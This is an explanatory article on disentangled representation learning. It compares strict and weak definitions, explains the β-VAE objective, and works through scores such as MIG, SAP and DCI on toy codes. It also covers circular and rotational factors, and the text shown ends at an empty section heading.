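# Weak and strict disentanglement: must each factor have its own latent dimension?

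## What is a disentangled representation?

A neural network that works with images turns each image into a list of numbers, called the network's representation of the image. A representation is disentangled when it separates the causes of variation in the data, so that one part of the list holds an object's colour, for example, and another part holds its shape. Researchers disagree about how strict the separation has to be. The most common definition, strict disentanglement, gives each cause exactly one number of its own. Looser definitions, called weak disentanglement, let a cause fill a block of several numbers, or let each combination of causes occupy its own region in the space of possible lists.

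### Codes and factors

Suppose each picture in a collection shows one object on a black background. The object is red, yellow or blue, and it is a square or a circle, so there are six kinds of picture. At 64 by 64 pixels and three colour channels, each picture takes 12,288 numbers to store, although the object's colour and shape determine everything in it.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that can exploit this. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder produces a picture from that code. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's pictures resemble the originals. Because the code is much shorter than the picture, the networks have to find a compact description. Each number in the code is one latent dimension, or coordinate, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. With two latent dimensions, the latent space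 is a plane, and every picture has a place on it.

The generative factors of this collection, or factors for short, are colour and shape. Each factor is a separate cause of variation in the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual assumption that nature or a computer program first draws a value for each factor, then produces an image from those values. The network is given only the images, not the factor values.

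A model can redraw pictures well without using one dimension of its code for colour and another for shape. Here are two codes for the six pictures.

| Picture | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red square | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| yellow square | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| blue square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| yellow circle | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| blue circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

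In Code A, the first coordinate is the colour and the second is the shape. Code B is Code A rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation loses no information, and a decoder that undoes it can redraw the pictures equally well. But in Code B, changing a red square to a red circle changes both coordinates, and a first coordinate of 0 could mean a red square or a blue circle. So Code A is disentangled in the strict sense and Code B is entangled.

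### Datasets with known factors

Researchers must know what the factors are to check whether a code separates them. Most experiments therefore use images generated from a list of factor values. Three datasets are especially common.

| Dataset | What the images show | Factors (number of values) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | a flat white shape on black | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
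| Shapes3D | a computer-drawn solid object against a floor and a wall | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | an object on the tip of a robot arm | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 1,036,800 in each of three versions |

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made *dSprites* as a unit test for disentanglement. They list colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white, so only five factors vary. Burgess and Kim (2018) released the *3D Shapes Dataset*, usually called Shapes3D. The six pictures above resemble a much reduced version of it. In all three datasets every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so the image counts are the products of the numbers in brackets. This also makes the factors independent by construction,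 so an object's colour gives no clue to its shape. Few natural collections of photographs have independent factors.

MPI3D comes closest to the physical world. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, mounted printed objects on a robot arm inside a closed black cage and photographed every combination of factors. They then made two simulated copies, one crude and one nearly identical to the photographs. Codes learned on simulated images worked poorly on real ones, but training settings transferred better. A model that did best on the crude simulation beat a randomly chosen model on real images 78% of the time. For the realistic simulation, the figure was 72%.

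### What people hope to gain

One hope is that people and simple programs can read the code. A program can sort the six pictures by shape using only the sign of Code A's second coordinate, whatever their colour. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) argue in *β-VAE* that if shape, colour and size sit in separate coordinates, a simple linear classifier that recognises the shape of a small green apple will do as well on a big red one. A second use is controlled editing. For example, we can recolour a red circle blue by changing its first coordinate from −1 to 1 and running the decoder.

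Researchers also hope to reuse the code in later tasks not planned for during training, with fewer labelled examples for each, and to handle new combinations of factors correctly. Suppose the training pictures include yellow squares, blue squares and blue circles but no yellow circles. A network that represents colour and shape separately may still handle a yellow circle correctly, because its training covered both yellow and circles. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, compare this with a person's ability to recognise a purple giraffe.

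The evidence for these last two hopes is mixed at best. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and could not confirm that more disentangled codes reduce the number of examples a later task needs. To test new combinations, Mahon and colleagues removed certain pairings of shape and size from the training images, trained several kinds of model, and then had a classifier read shape and size from the codes of the missing pairings. With the β-VAE, a popular model, the classifier's score for shape on Shapes3D was 96 on an ordinary random test set and 33 on the missing pairings, where 0 is the level of guessing. On dSprites the score fell from 82 to 0. Models with better disentanglement scores tended to do better on the new pairings, but none came close to the generalization described in the purple giraffe example.

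### The β-VAE and its price

The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues is the reference point for most later work. It builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a small cloud of codes for each image instead of a single point. For each latent dimension the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the cloud, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The designer also fixes a prior, a target distribution for the codes, usually a standard Gaussian in every dimension with the dimensions independent of one another. Training then maximises

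L = E<sub>q(z|x)</sub>[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z the code, q(z|x) the encoder's cloud for that image, p(x|z) the probability the decoder gives to the image when it receives the code z, and p(z) the prior. The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is the average log probability of the original image over codes from the cloud, and it is high when the decoder redraws the image well. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the cloud departs from the prior. It is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every dimension. If it is zero for every image, all images have the same cloud and the code carries no information. The number β sets the weight of the KL term. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary VAE objective. Higgins and colleagues proposed setting β above 1 to push the code harder towards the prior, whose dimensions are independent.

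For Gaussian clouds, each dimension adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the KL term. Suppose one dimension holds the shape, with squares at −1, circles at 1 and a spread of 0.3. That dimension adds about 1.25 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). At β = 1, encoding the shape gives a better objective than leaving the dimension blank if it raises the log probability of the image by more than 1.25. At β = 4, the increase has to be more than 5. A wider spread would shrink the KL term, but the clouds for squares and circles would then overlap, and the decoder would sometimes draw the wrong shape. So as β rises, the code becomes less precise, and a factor that affects few pixels can drop out of it.

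*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes a case of this, in which some β-VAEs with β = 4 failed to model the rotation of a cube and the decoder instead drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, showed the same effect in reverse. They gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites images and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass to the decoder. At 3.1 nats, only the position was right in the redrawn images. Scale appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, proved that, in general, the reconstruction term at the optimum can never improve as β increases.

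It is less obvious why a larger β should also line the coordinates up with the factors. Burgess and colleagues note that factors differ in how much they matter for redrawing the image, so the model does best to encode them with different precision. The usual encoder can only set precision separately for each coordinate, which favours one coordinate per factor. However, *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) showed that with the standard prior the objective does not change when the code rotates, and that β mainly controls how much the clouds overlap. The two arguments seem compatible. Codes A and B score the same if the clouds are equally wide in both directions. But if colour needs finer precision than shape, Code B would need tilted clouds, which the usual encoder cannot produce.

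Nobody has a formula for the best β. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated 3D faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities, choosing by a disentanglement score or by eye. Burgess and colleagues proposed avoiding the trade-off by gradually increasing the amount of information the latent code is allowed to carry during training. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that such hand-designed schedules are hard to control across datasets, and still treats the best β as practically impossible to find.

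### Looking inside a code: the latent traversal

Researchers usually inspect a representation by eye with a latent traversal. They encode one image, change one coordinate in steps while holding the others fixed, and decode each result. The coordinate commonly runs from −3 to 3, since nearly all of a standard Gaussian lies in that range. In Code A, traversing the first coordinate from a blue square gives a row of squares that change from blue through yellow to red. In Code B, traversing the first coordinate from the same blue square, from 1.41 down to −1.41, ends at a red circle and passes through a yellow shape between a square and a circle.

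Burgess and colleagues used traversals to compare two models on pictures of a blurred dot that varied in only two factors, its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these factors over four latent dimensions, and at some points a small step along a dimension made the dot jump or appear twice. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, and small steps moved the dot slightly. On the celebrity photographs, Higgins and colleagues found that an ordinary VAE changed the direction of the head together with emotion, glasses and gender, while their model changed little besides the head's direction.

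A traversal changes only one coordinate at a time, though, so it suits codes that give each factor a single coordinate. If a factor is encoded in a block of several dimensions, a row of decoded images may show only part of it, or no change a person can name.

### Weak supervision and weak disentanglement

Weak disentanglement is often confused with weak supervision. A representation is weakly disentangled if the factors can be recovered from it, whether or not each has its own latent dimension. Weak supervision means training with few labels or only indirect hints about the factors.

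Interest in weak supervision grew after Locatello and several co-authors proved that, without built-in assumptions about models and data, no method can be guaranteed to find a disentangled code from unlabelled images alone. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, distinguish three forms of weak supervision. In restricted labelling, the researcher labels only some factors, for instance the colour of each picture but not its shape. Match pairing supplies pairs of images that share a factor, such as colour, without giving its value. This is useful because it is often easier to find two people wearing the same glasses than to invent labels for styles of glasses. Rank pairing supplies two images and indicates which has more of some factor, such as the larger object. Another option is to use ordinary labels for only a few images. Locatello, Tschannen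 and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, found that a very small number of labels was enough, even when they were imprecise or covered only some of the factors.

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) used weak supervision to pursue strict disentanglement, in which each factor has its own coordinate. They trained models on pairs of images that differ in a few factors, with no information about which factors differed or how many. The resulting codes were also useful in later tasks, including abstract reasoning and prediction on shifted data, a better result than the earlier one for models trained without supervision.

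*Leveraging Relational Information for Learning Weakly Disentangled Representations* (Valenti and Bacciu, 2022) introduced the term weak disentanglement in its region version, where each combination of factor values, such as "yellow circle", has its own region of the latent space. The model also learns from a small set of labelled images, so it is both weakly supervised and weakly disentangled, which has made the two terms easier to confuse. MTD, a model in Mahon and colleagues' comparison, uses full labels and reserves a block of dimensions for each factor, so it is strongly supervised but weakly disentangled in the block sense.

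## What does the rule of one dimension per factor require?

The earliest descriptions of disentanglement allowed a factor to use several latent dimensions. A one-to-one match between factors and dimensions became standard later, largely through the scores researchers use to compare models.

### How the wording changed

Mahon and colleagues trace the idea to Yoshua Bengio's *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009), which argued that a highly compressed code is usually entangled, so nobody can interpret one part of it without the rest. The alternative was a longer code in which "individual bits or small subsets of these bits can be interpreted". Bengio's example was speech, where some bits, not necessarily just one, might describe the speaker and others the sound the speaker is making.

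In Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), a representation disentangles the factors if a simple rule, such as a linear one, can predict them from it. Ideally, the rule "only depends on a few elements of the representation". Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) write in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* that most disentanglement scores rest on a definition from *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). The review advises separating as many factors as possible and losing as little information as is practical, because it is hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need. It does not specify how many dimensions each factor should have.

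Mahon and colleagues summarize the early definition as "each neuron represents a single factor", which still lets a factor use several neurons. This is slightly stricter than Bengio's own wording, which allows a small group of bits to have meaning only when read together.

By 2018 some researchers wanted a stricter rule. Chen, Li and colleagues wrote in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) that a truly disentangled model "should only contain one latent variable that is related to ...". Locatello and colleagues described the key intuition similarly, saying that a change in one factor should change one element of the code, and added that the idea extends to groups. Both wordings are still in use. In *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024), each unit of the code depends on only one factor, but a factor could have several units. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations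 for Images* (2024) uses a score that measures "whether each generative factor is encoded by a single latent unit", although a unit there may be a whole vector.

Mahon and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring the stricter reading. If a factor may use any group of dimensions, a person looking for it has to check every group, and a code with ten dimensions has 1,023 groups but only ten single dimensions. Even if the person knows what a group represents, the meaning of each dimension in it may still be unclear.

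### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, split disentanglement into three properties:

- A code is modular if each latent dimension carries information about at most one factor.
- It is compact if only one dimension, or a few, carry each factor.
- It is explicit if a simple rule, usually a linear one, turns the code into factor values.

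Eastwood and Williams (2018) independently arrived at nearly the same properties, which they called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The strict rule requires the strongest form of compactness, in which each factor has one latent dimension rather than a few.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues use rectangles to show that a code can be modular without being compact. Suppose a model encodes rectangles of different lengths x and widths y as (x, x², y, y³). A rectangle 5 cm long and 3 cm wide has the code (5, 25, 3, 27). If the length grows to 6 cm, the code becomes (6, 36, 3, 27), and only the two numbers that describe length change. The code is modular because each number describes only one factor, but it is not compact in the strict sense because each factor has two dimensions.

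Any code with a single dimension gives the opposite case. Suppose a rectangle's length x and width y are whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the code is 10x + y. A rectangle 5 cm long and 3 cm wide becomes 53. This code is as compact as possible and loses no information, but it is not modular because its only dimension mixes the two factors. It is not very explicit either, because a program has to extract the last digit to find the width, which no linear rule can do.

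Explicitness can also occur without the other two properties. In Code B, the rotated code for the six coloured shapes, each coordinate mixes colour and shape, and recovering either factor takes both coordinates. But the sum of the coordinates gives the colour and their difference gives the shape, so two linear rules recover both factors.

Researchers have required different combinations of these properties. Ridgeway and Mozer sorted the main proposals up to 2018, including the one by Kim and Mnih (2018), who built the FactorVAE model.

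| Proposal | Modularity | Compactness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Kim and Mnih | yes | yes | no |
| Eastwood and Williams | yes | yes | yes |
| Ridgeway and Mozer | yes | no | yes |

In *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016), Ridgeway described a good representation as compact, but in 2018 Ridgeway and Mozer argued that forcing a code to be compact can make it less useful.

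The score of Higgins and colleagues tests only for modularity. The researcher picks a factor, draws many pairs of images that agree in that factor and differ at random in the others, and averages the absolute differences between the codes of each pair. A dimension that encodes the chosen factor should show almost no difference. A simple classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the images shared, and its accuracy is the score. The classifier can be equally accurate whether one dimension or two encode the factor.

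A code can also score highly when its dimensions mix factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a code with three factors and three dimensions in which each dimension copies one of two factors, chosen at random each time. Every dimension mixes two factors, yet the classifier's accuracy was 0.9967.

In Kim and Mnih's version, the classifier's only input is the dimension that varies least when one factor is fixed, and it assigns each dimension to one factor by majority vote. It can assign two dimensions to the same factor, so a code that spreads colour over two dimensions can still get a perfect score. The score seems to test modularity but not compactness, and Sepliarskaia and colleagues classify it the same way.

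### The strict rule in symbols

Call the true factors v₁, …, v<sub>K</sub> and the latent dimensions z₁, …, z<sub>K</sub>. The code is strictly disentangled if

z<sub>i</sub> = h<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>π(i)</sub>) for every i

Here π is a reordering of the factors, and each h<sub>i</sub> is an invertible function of one variable, so different factor values always give different codes. The code equals the true factors, except that their order may change and each may be on a new scale. If the code has more dimensions than there are factors, the extra ones must carry no information about any factor.

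The rule allows the exceptions because the images don't determine these choices. Swapping Code A's two coordinates, or reversing its colour scale, gives a code that is just as good. Code B fails because each of its coordinates depends on both factors.

For continuous factors, we can also check the definition with a table of derivatives, which shows how fast each coordinate changes as each factor changes. In a strictly disentangled code, every row and every column has exactly one non-zero entry. Locatello and colleagues call two sets of variables completely entangled when no entry is zero.

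Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, use information theory to define the match between a coordinate and a factor. For factors with discrete values, they require I(z<sub>i</sub>; v<sub>k</sub>) = H(z<sub>i</sub>) = H(v<sub>k</sub>). H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. The equation holds only if the coordinate and the factor determine each other, which rules out a coordinate that encodes anything beyond the factor. Suppose the researcher's list of factors includes whether a person wears glasses, and a coordinate encodes both this and the style of the glasses. The coordinate determines the factor, but not the reverse. Do and Tran call this partial interpretability. They object that such a coordinate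 can get full marks on Eastwood and Williams's scores, because those scores only cover the factors on the list.

The strict definition does not require explicitness in the linear sense, because h<sub>i</sub> can be any invertible function. A code that stores the fifteenth power of each factor is strictly disentangled, although a linear function would predict the factors from it badly.

### Scoring a code with MIG

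Three scores are especially common: the mutual information gap (MIG), the separated attribute predictability score (SAP), and DCI, a set of scores named after Eastwood and Williams's terms. All of them start with a table that has a row for each latent dimension and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how strongly that dimension relates to that factor. Comparing the entries in a row tests modularity, because a modular dimension has only one large entry, and comparing the entries in a column tests compactness.

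Chen and colleagues introduced MIG, which compares entries in a column. It is

MIG = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> [I(z<sub>best</sub>; v<sub>k</sub>) − I(z<sub>next</sub>; v<sub>k</sub>)] / H(v<sub>k</sub>)

For each factor, z<sub>best</sub> is the dimension with the most information about it and z<sub>next</sub> is the dimension with the second most. The gap between these two amounts, divided by the factor's entropy, lies between 0 and 1, and MIG is the average over the K factors. Chen and colleagues chose the gap instead of just the highest value because the gap is small when a code is rotated, as in Code B, and when a second dimension repeats information that the best one already holds.

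We can compute MIG by hand for the six coloured shapes. Colour has three equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Shape has two, so its entropy is 1 bit. We add two codes to Codes A and B. Code C has three dimensions: the first is 1 for red pictures and 0 otherwise, the second is 1 for blue pictures and 0 otherwise, and the third is the shape. Code D numbers the pictures from 1 to 6 in its first dimension and leaves its second blank, so it resembles the code 10x + y.

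| Code | Dimension | Information about colour (bits) | Information about shape (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | colour | 1.58 | 0 |
| A | shape | 0 | 1 |
| B | first mixture | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| B | second mixture | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| C | red or not | 0.92 | 0 |
| C | blue or not | 0.92 | 0 |
| C | shape | 0 | 1 |
| D | picture number | 1.58 | 1 |
| D | blank | 0 | 0 |

The 0.92 in Code C is the initial 1.58 bits of uncertainty about colour minus the average uncertainty left once the "red or not" dimension is known. A third of the time, that dimension is 1 and the colour is certain. Two thirds of the time it is 0, and the picture could be yellow or blue, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average left is about 0.67 bits, and subtracting the unrounded values gives about 0.92.

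For Code A, the gap is (1.58 − 0)/1.58 = 1 for colour and (1 − 0)/1 = 1 for shape, so MIG is 1. For Code C, the gap for shape is still 1, but for colour it is (0.92 − 0.92)/1.58 = 0. MIG is the average, 0.5, which is half the score of Code A, although Code C loses no information and none of its dimensions mixes colour with shape. If Code C also stored the shape twice, MIG would be 0, the same as for Code B, in which every dimension mixes the factors. The rectangle code (x, x², y, y³) also scores 0, because it has two dimensions for each factor. So MIG can be low because the factors are entangled, or only because some of them have several dimensions.

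A high MIG can also mislead. Code D has a gap of 1 for both factors, and so a MIG of 1, although one dimension holds both. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that this happened in practice when simple data and a large β led a single latent variable to absorb all the factors, and MIG became large. The researchers had to exclude these cases from their experiments. Do and Tran proposed a variant, JEMMIG, that includes the joint entropy of the factor and its best dimension. Lower scores are better. For colour, JEMMIG is 0 bits for Code A, 1 bit for Code D and 1.58 bits for Code C, so the modular Code C scores worse than the mixed Code D.

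Mahon and colleagues point out a related problem with MIG, which can choose the same dimension as the best one for two factors. Suppose there are only two colours and two shapes, and one dimension predicts either factor with 75% accuracy while the other is noise. MIG is about 0.19. If the noisy dimension comes to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the model is closer to a one-to-one code, but MIG falls to about 0.13 because the gap between the best and second-best dimensions for shape has narrowed. Mahon and colleagues found that SAP and DCI also fall in this case, and proposed scores based on single-neuron classifiers instead.

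Implementations of MIG also differ in whether they compute the score from the mean of the encoder's output distribution or from a random sample of it. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both, and the noise in the random samples lowers the score.

### SAP and DCI

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed SAP. It has the same form as MIG but measures how well each dimension alone predicts each factor:

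SAP = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> [S(z<sub>best</sub>, v<sub>k</sub>) − S(z<sub>next</sub>, v<sub>k</sub>)]

For a factor with continuous values, S is R², the share of the factor's variation that a straight line explains. For a category such as shape, S is the accuracy of a classifier that applies thresholds to the dimension, averaged over the categories. Because chance accuracy is above zero, even a perfect code can score well below 1. In Code A, the colour dimension predicts colour perfectly, but a classifier using the shape dimension still gets colour right a third of the time by chance. The gap is 0.67 for colour and 0.5 for shape, so SAP is 0.58. For Code C it is 0.25.

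SAP also depends on how well a straight line relates each factor to a single dimension. Sepliarskaia and colleagues computed SAP for a code that stores the fifteenth power of each of two factors. The code is strictly disentangled, but its SAP is 0.32. SAP therefore measures compactness together with the explicitness of individual dimensions.

DCI keeps the properties apart. Eastwood and Williams train a model to predict each factor from the whole code, and record how much the prediction of factor k relies on dimension i. Call this importance R<sub>ik</sub>. For disentanglement, which is modularity, divide each row by its sum to get P<sub>ik</sub>. Then

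D<sub>i</sub> = 1 + Σ<sub>k</sub> P<sub>ik</sub> log<sub>K</sub> P<sub>ik</sub>

D<sub>i</sub> is 1 if dimension i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is an average in which more important dimensions count for more. For completeness, which is compactness, divide each column by its sum to get Q<sub>ik</sub>. With N latent dimensions,

C<sub>k</sub> = 1 + Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>ik</sub> log<sub>N</sub> Q<sub>ik</sub>

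C<sub>k</sub> is 1 if a single dimension carries factor k, and the overall C is the average over factors. Informativeness is high when the prediction error is close to zero. Some papers, including one by Sepliarskaia and colleagues, use the name DCI for D alone.

The table below compares MIG with these scores. It assumes that a predictor relies equally on all the dimensions it needs.

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement (D) | DCI completeness (C) |
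|---|---|---|---|
| A: one dimension per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: both dimensions mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: colour in two dimensions | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| D: everything in one dimension | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DCI distinguishes all four codes, and only its completeness score drops for Code C. But that score depends on the kind of predictor, because when two dimensions hold the same information, as in the rectangle code, a predictor may use either or both. Ridgeway and Mozer also objected that the researcher must choose the predictor's settings, such as the depth of its decision trees. And D can be low for a nearly modular code. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe eleven dimensions that each have 80% of their importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other ten, which gives a D of only 0.6.

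Informativeness also depends on the predictor, since a powerful one can extract factors from a code when a linear one cannot. *DCI-ES* (2022) therefore adds one score for explicitness, based on how complex a predictor must be to use the code, and another for the code's size. Ridgeway and Mozer measure explicitness more simply, by how well logistic regression can identify each factor value from the whole code.

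The choice of score can decide which model looks better. Kumar and colleagues compared a β-VAE with β = 60 to their own model, DIP-VAE-I, on dSprites. DIP-VAE-I reconstructed the images far more accurately, with an error per pixel of 0.0018 against 0.0113, and did better on the score of Higgins and colleagues, with 98.7 against 95.7. But it did far worse on SAP, with 0.19 against 0.55. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to DIP-VAE-I keeping all its latent dimensions active, which may lead it to split one factor across several dimensions when there are few factors to encode. They trusted SAP because it agreed with what they saw in latent traversals, but this is weak support because traversals also favour codes with one dimension per factor.

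Kumar and colleagues described disentangled factors as occupying "disjoint subsets of the feature dimensions", and they acknowledged that a code can have a low SAP and still be well disentangled if several dimensions follow the same factor and no other. For such codes, they suggested grouping correlated dimensions and scoring the groups. Chen and colleagues likewise noted that MIG can be applied to vectors as well as single coordinates.

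## Why is one dimension per factor too strict?

Most objections to the strict rule concern compactness, the requirement that each factor fit into one dimension. Some are geometric, so better training cannot resolve them. Others are about how networks learn, or whether strict codes are useful once learned.

### Factors that go round in a circle

Take images of an arrow that can point in any direction. Turning the arrow through 360° brings it back to where it started, so its orientation is a point on a circle, not on a line. Suppose an encoder stores the angle θ as a single number f(θ), and suppose f is continuous, so a small turn changes the number only slightly. Define

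g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°)

If a continuous encoder f maps an arrow's angle θ to a single number, then g(θ) = f(θ + 180°) − f(θ) is the difference between the codes of the reversed arrow and the original. Because f(360°) = f(0°), we get g(180°) = f(0°) − f(180°) = −g(0°). So either g(0°) is zero or g has opposite signs at 0° and 180°. Since g is continuous, it must be zero at some angle θ, where f(θ) = f(θ + 180°). Two arrows pointing in opposite directions then have the same code, so no decoder can draw both correctly.

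One way to store an angle in a single dimension is to give up continuity. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of disentanglement scores, notes that an angle stored as one value between 0 and 2π has a break at 2π. In degrees, arrows at 359° and 1° look nearly the same, but their codes differ by 358. The code halfway between them is 180, which stands for an arrow pointing the opposite way.

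The other solution is to add a second coordinate. Ridgeway and Mozer propose the code (sin θ, cos θ), which keeps similar orientations close together. The arrows at 359° and 1° become (−0.02, 1.00) and (0.02, 1.00), and opposite arrows are always 2 apart, the greatest possible distance. But neither coordinate alone determines the angle. For example, sin θ is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°.

Scores built for strict codes penalise this solution heavily. Suppose the arrow points in one of four directions, 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, with equal probability, so that its orientation has an entropy of 2 bits. The sine is 0 for two of the directions and 1 or −1 for the others, so it carries 1.5 bits, as does the cosine. The MIG for orientation is therefore 0, because there is no gap between the two best dimensions. Numbering the directions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one dimension gets the maximum score of 1, although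 this code puts 270° as far as possible from its neighbour 0°.

Trained networks have the same problem. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021), autoencoders with a single latent dimension learned to reproduce a circle, but with a break at one point. When the data was a trefoil knot, a closed loop tied in three-dimensional space, the code crossed itself with two latent dimensions, and near-perfect reproduction required three latent dimensions.

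Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, trained a variant of the β-VAE on a small grid world in which horizontal position, vertical position and colour were all circular. An object leaving the grid at one edge came back at the opposite edge, and its colour changed in steps around a circle. The model gave each factor one dimension and lost the circular structure. The paper also presents a hand-built code that preserves this structure with a sine and cosine pair for each factor, six dimensions in all.

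The proof applies only to factors that return to their starting value, such as angles. An object's size, or its position on a stage with edges, fits on a line. The proof also doesn't strictly apply to a dataset with a small set of angles, such as the 40 orientations in dSprites, because a continuous function can change sharply between two of those angles. But the encoder must still give two similar images very different codes.

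### Rotations in three dimensions

The order of two rotations can affect an object's final orientation. For example, if a die has the six on top and you tip it a quarter turn towards you, then spin it a quarter turn anticlockwise as seen from above, the six ends up facing right. If you spin it first, the six stays on top, and tipping the die then turns the six to face you.

Suppose a code had one coordinate for tipping and another for spinning, and each turn changed only its own coordinate, in a way that did not depend on the other. Tipping then spinning would give the same pair of numbers as spinning then tipping, so the two different orientations they produce would share one code. The same problem arises if each axis has a block of several dimensions, because changes to separate blocks also give the same result in either order.

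Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about the three axes are not separate factors, although they look like natural ones. Their definition is based on transformations such as turning and moving. It still allows a code to separate orientation as a whole from colour, because painting a die and turning it gives the same result in either order. Orientation therefore needs its own block of dimensions. A continuous block that covers every orientation needs more than three coordinates, much as a flat map cannot show the whole globe without a cut.

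This problem does not arise in the common datasets. The shapes in dSprites rotate only in the image plane, and orientation in Shapes3D is a rotation about one axis. A high score on either dataset is therefore not evidence that a model could handle an object rotating freely in three dimensions.

### Factors with several dimensions of their own

A person's pose depends on the angle of every joint. If a researcher lists pose as one factor, no continuous code can fit it into one dimension, even though no joint turns a full circle. Someone who raises an arm, bends a knee, lowers the arm and straightens the knee returns to the starting pose. These movements form a closed loop, so the proof for the arrow applies, and two different poses on the loop must have the same one-dimensional code.

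A discontinuous code can still pack several numbers into one, as 10x + y does for rectangles. Such a code loses no information, but it puts similar poses far apart and different ones close together. If x and y are the angles of the arm and knee on a scale from 1 to 9, then (5, 9) becomes 59 and (6, 1) becomes 61, which are close even though the knee has moved from one extreme to the other.

A defender of the strict rule can reply that pose is many factors, one for each joint, just as the two joints of the robot arm in MPI3D count as two factors. This works for joints, but it makes whether a code counts as disentangled depend on the researcher's list of factors. In the grid world of Higgins and colleagues, the list could be horizontal position, vertical position and colour, or just position and colour. A code that stores position along two diagonal axes is entangled under the longer list but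 disentangled under the shorter one. Higgins and colleagues treat colour similarly, allowing it either one dimension for hue or three for red, green and blue.

Valenti and Bacciu go further and suggest that some factors may appear in the data only when mixed with others, or may not be worth separating. Mixing is unavoidable for tumbling objects such as the die, and convenient for joints.

### Are minimal codes harder to learn?

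Ridgeway and Mozer also argue that requiring compactness can make training harder. Forcing a network to find a minimal code leaves few acceptable solutions, so training may stop at a local optimum, a poor solution that no small adjustment improves. A redundant code can store the same information in many equivalent ways, and training only has to find one of them. *Measuring Disentanglement* repeats the argument. Ridgeway and Mozer did not test it in their experiments on recognising people and birds, where every network had a 500-dimensional code.

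In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained a VAE on images of an L-shaped tile turned to different angles. They made the latent space a circle, which is the right shape for the factor and has no room for anything else. The encoder mapped each image to a point in the plane, then divided that point by its distance from the centre to place it on the circle. Of the three training runs shown, which differed only in their random initialization, one learned the correct code. In the other two, the path of points in the plane crossed itself in a figure eight, and the codes on the circle had breaks.

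They also proved that a figure eight cannot turn into a simple loop if the code changes smoothly during training and never gives two angles the same value. Real training moves in small jumps, so it can turn a figure eight into a simple loop, but this may take many passes through the data. An encoder can also start by winding around the circle the wrong number of times, which is similarly hard to undo.

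So a latent space with no spare dimensions can produce local optima even when it suits the factor perfectly. It is less clear whether extra dimensions remove them. When Esmaeili and colleagues decoded directly from the plane and only encouraged the points to stay near the circle, training was far more likely to end in a broken code. It helped to keep the circle as the latent space but let the encoder output a distribution with several peaks, so that the code for an image could switch from one peak to another without passing through bad solutions.

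### Factor disintegration

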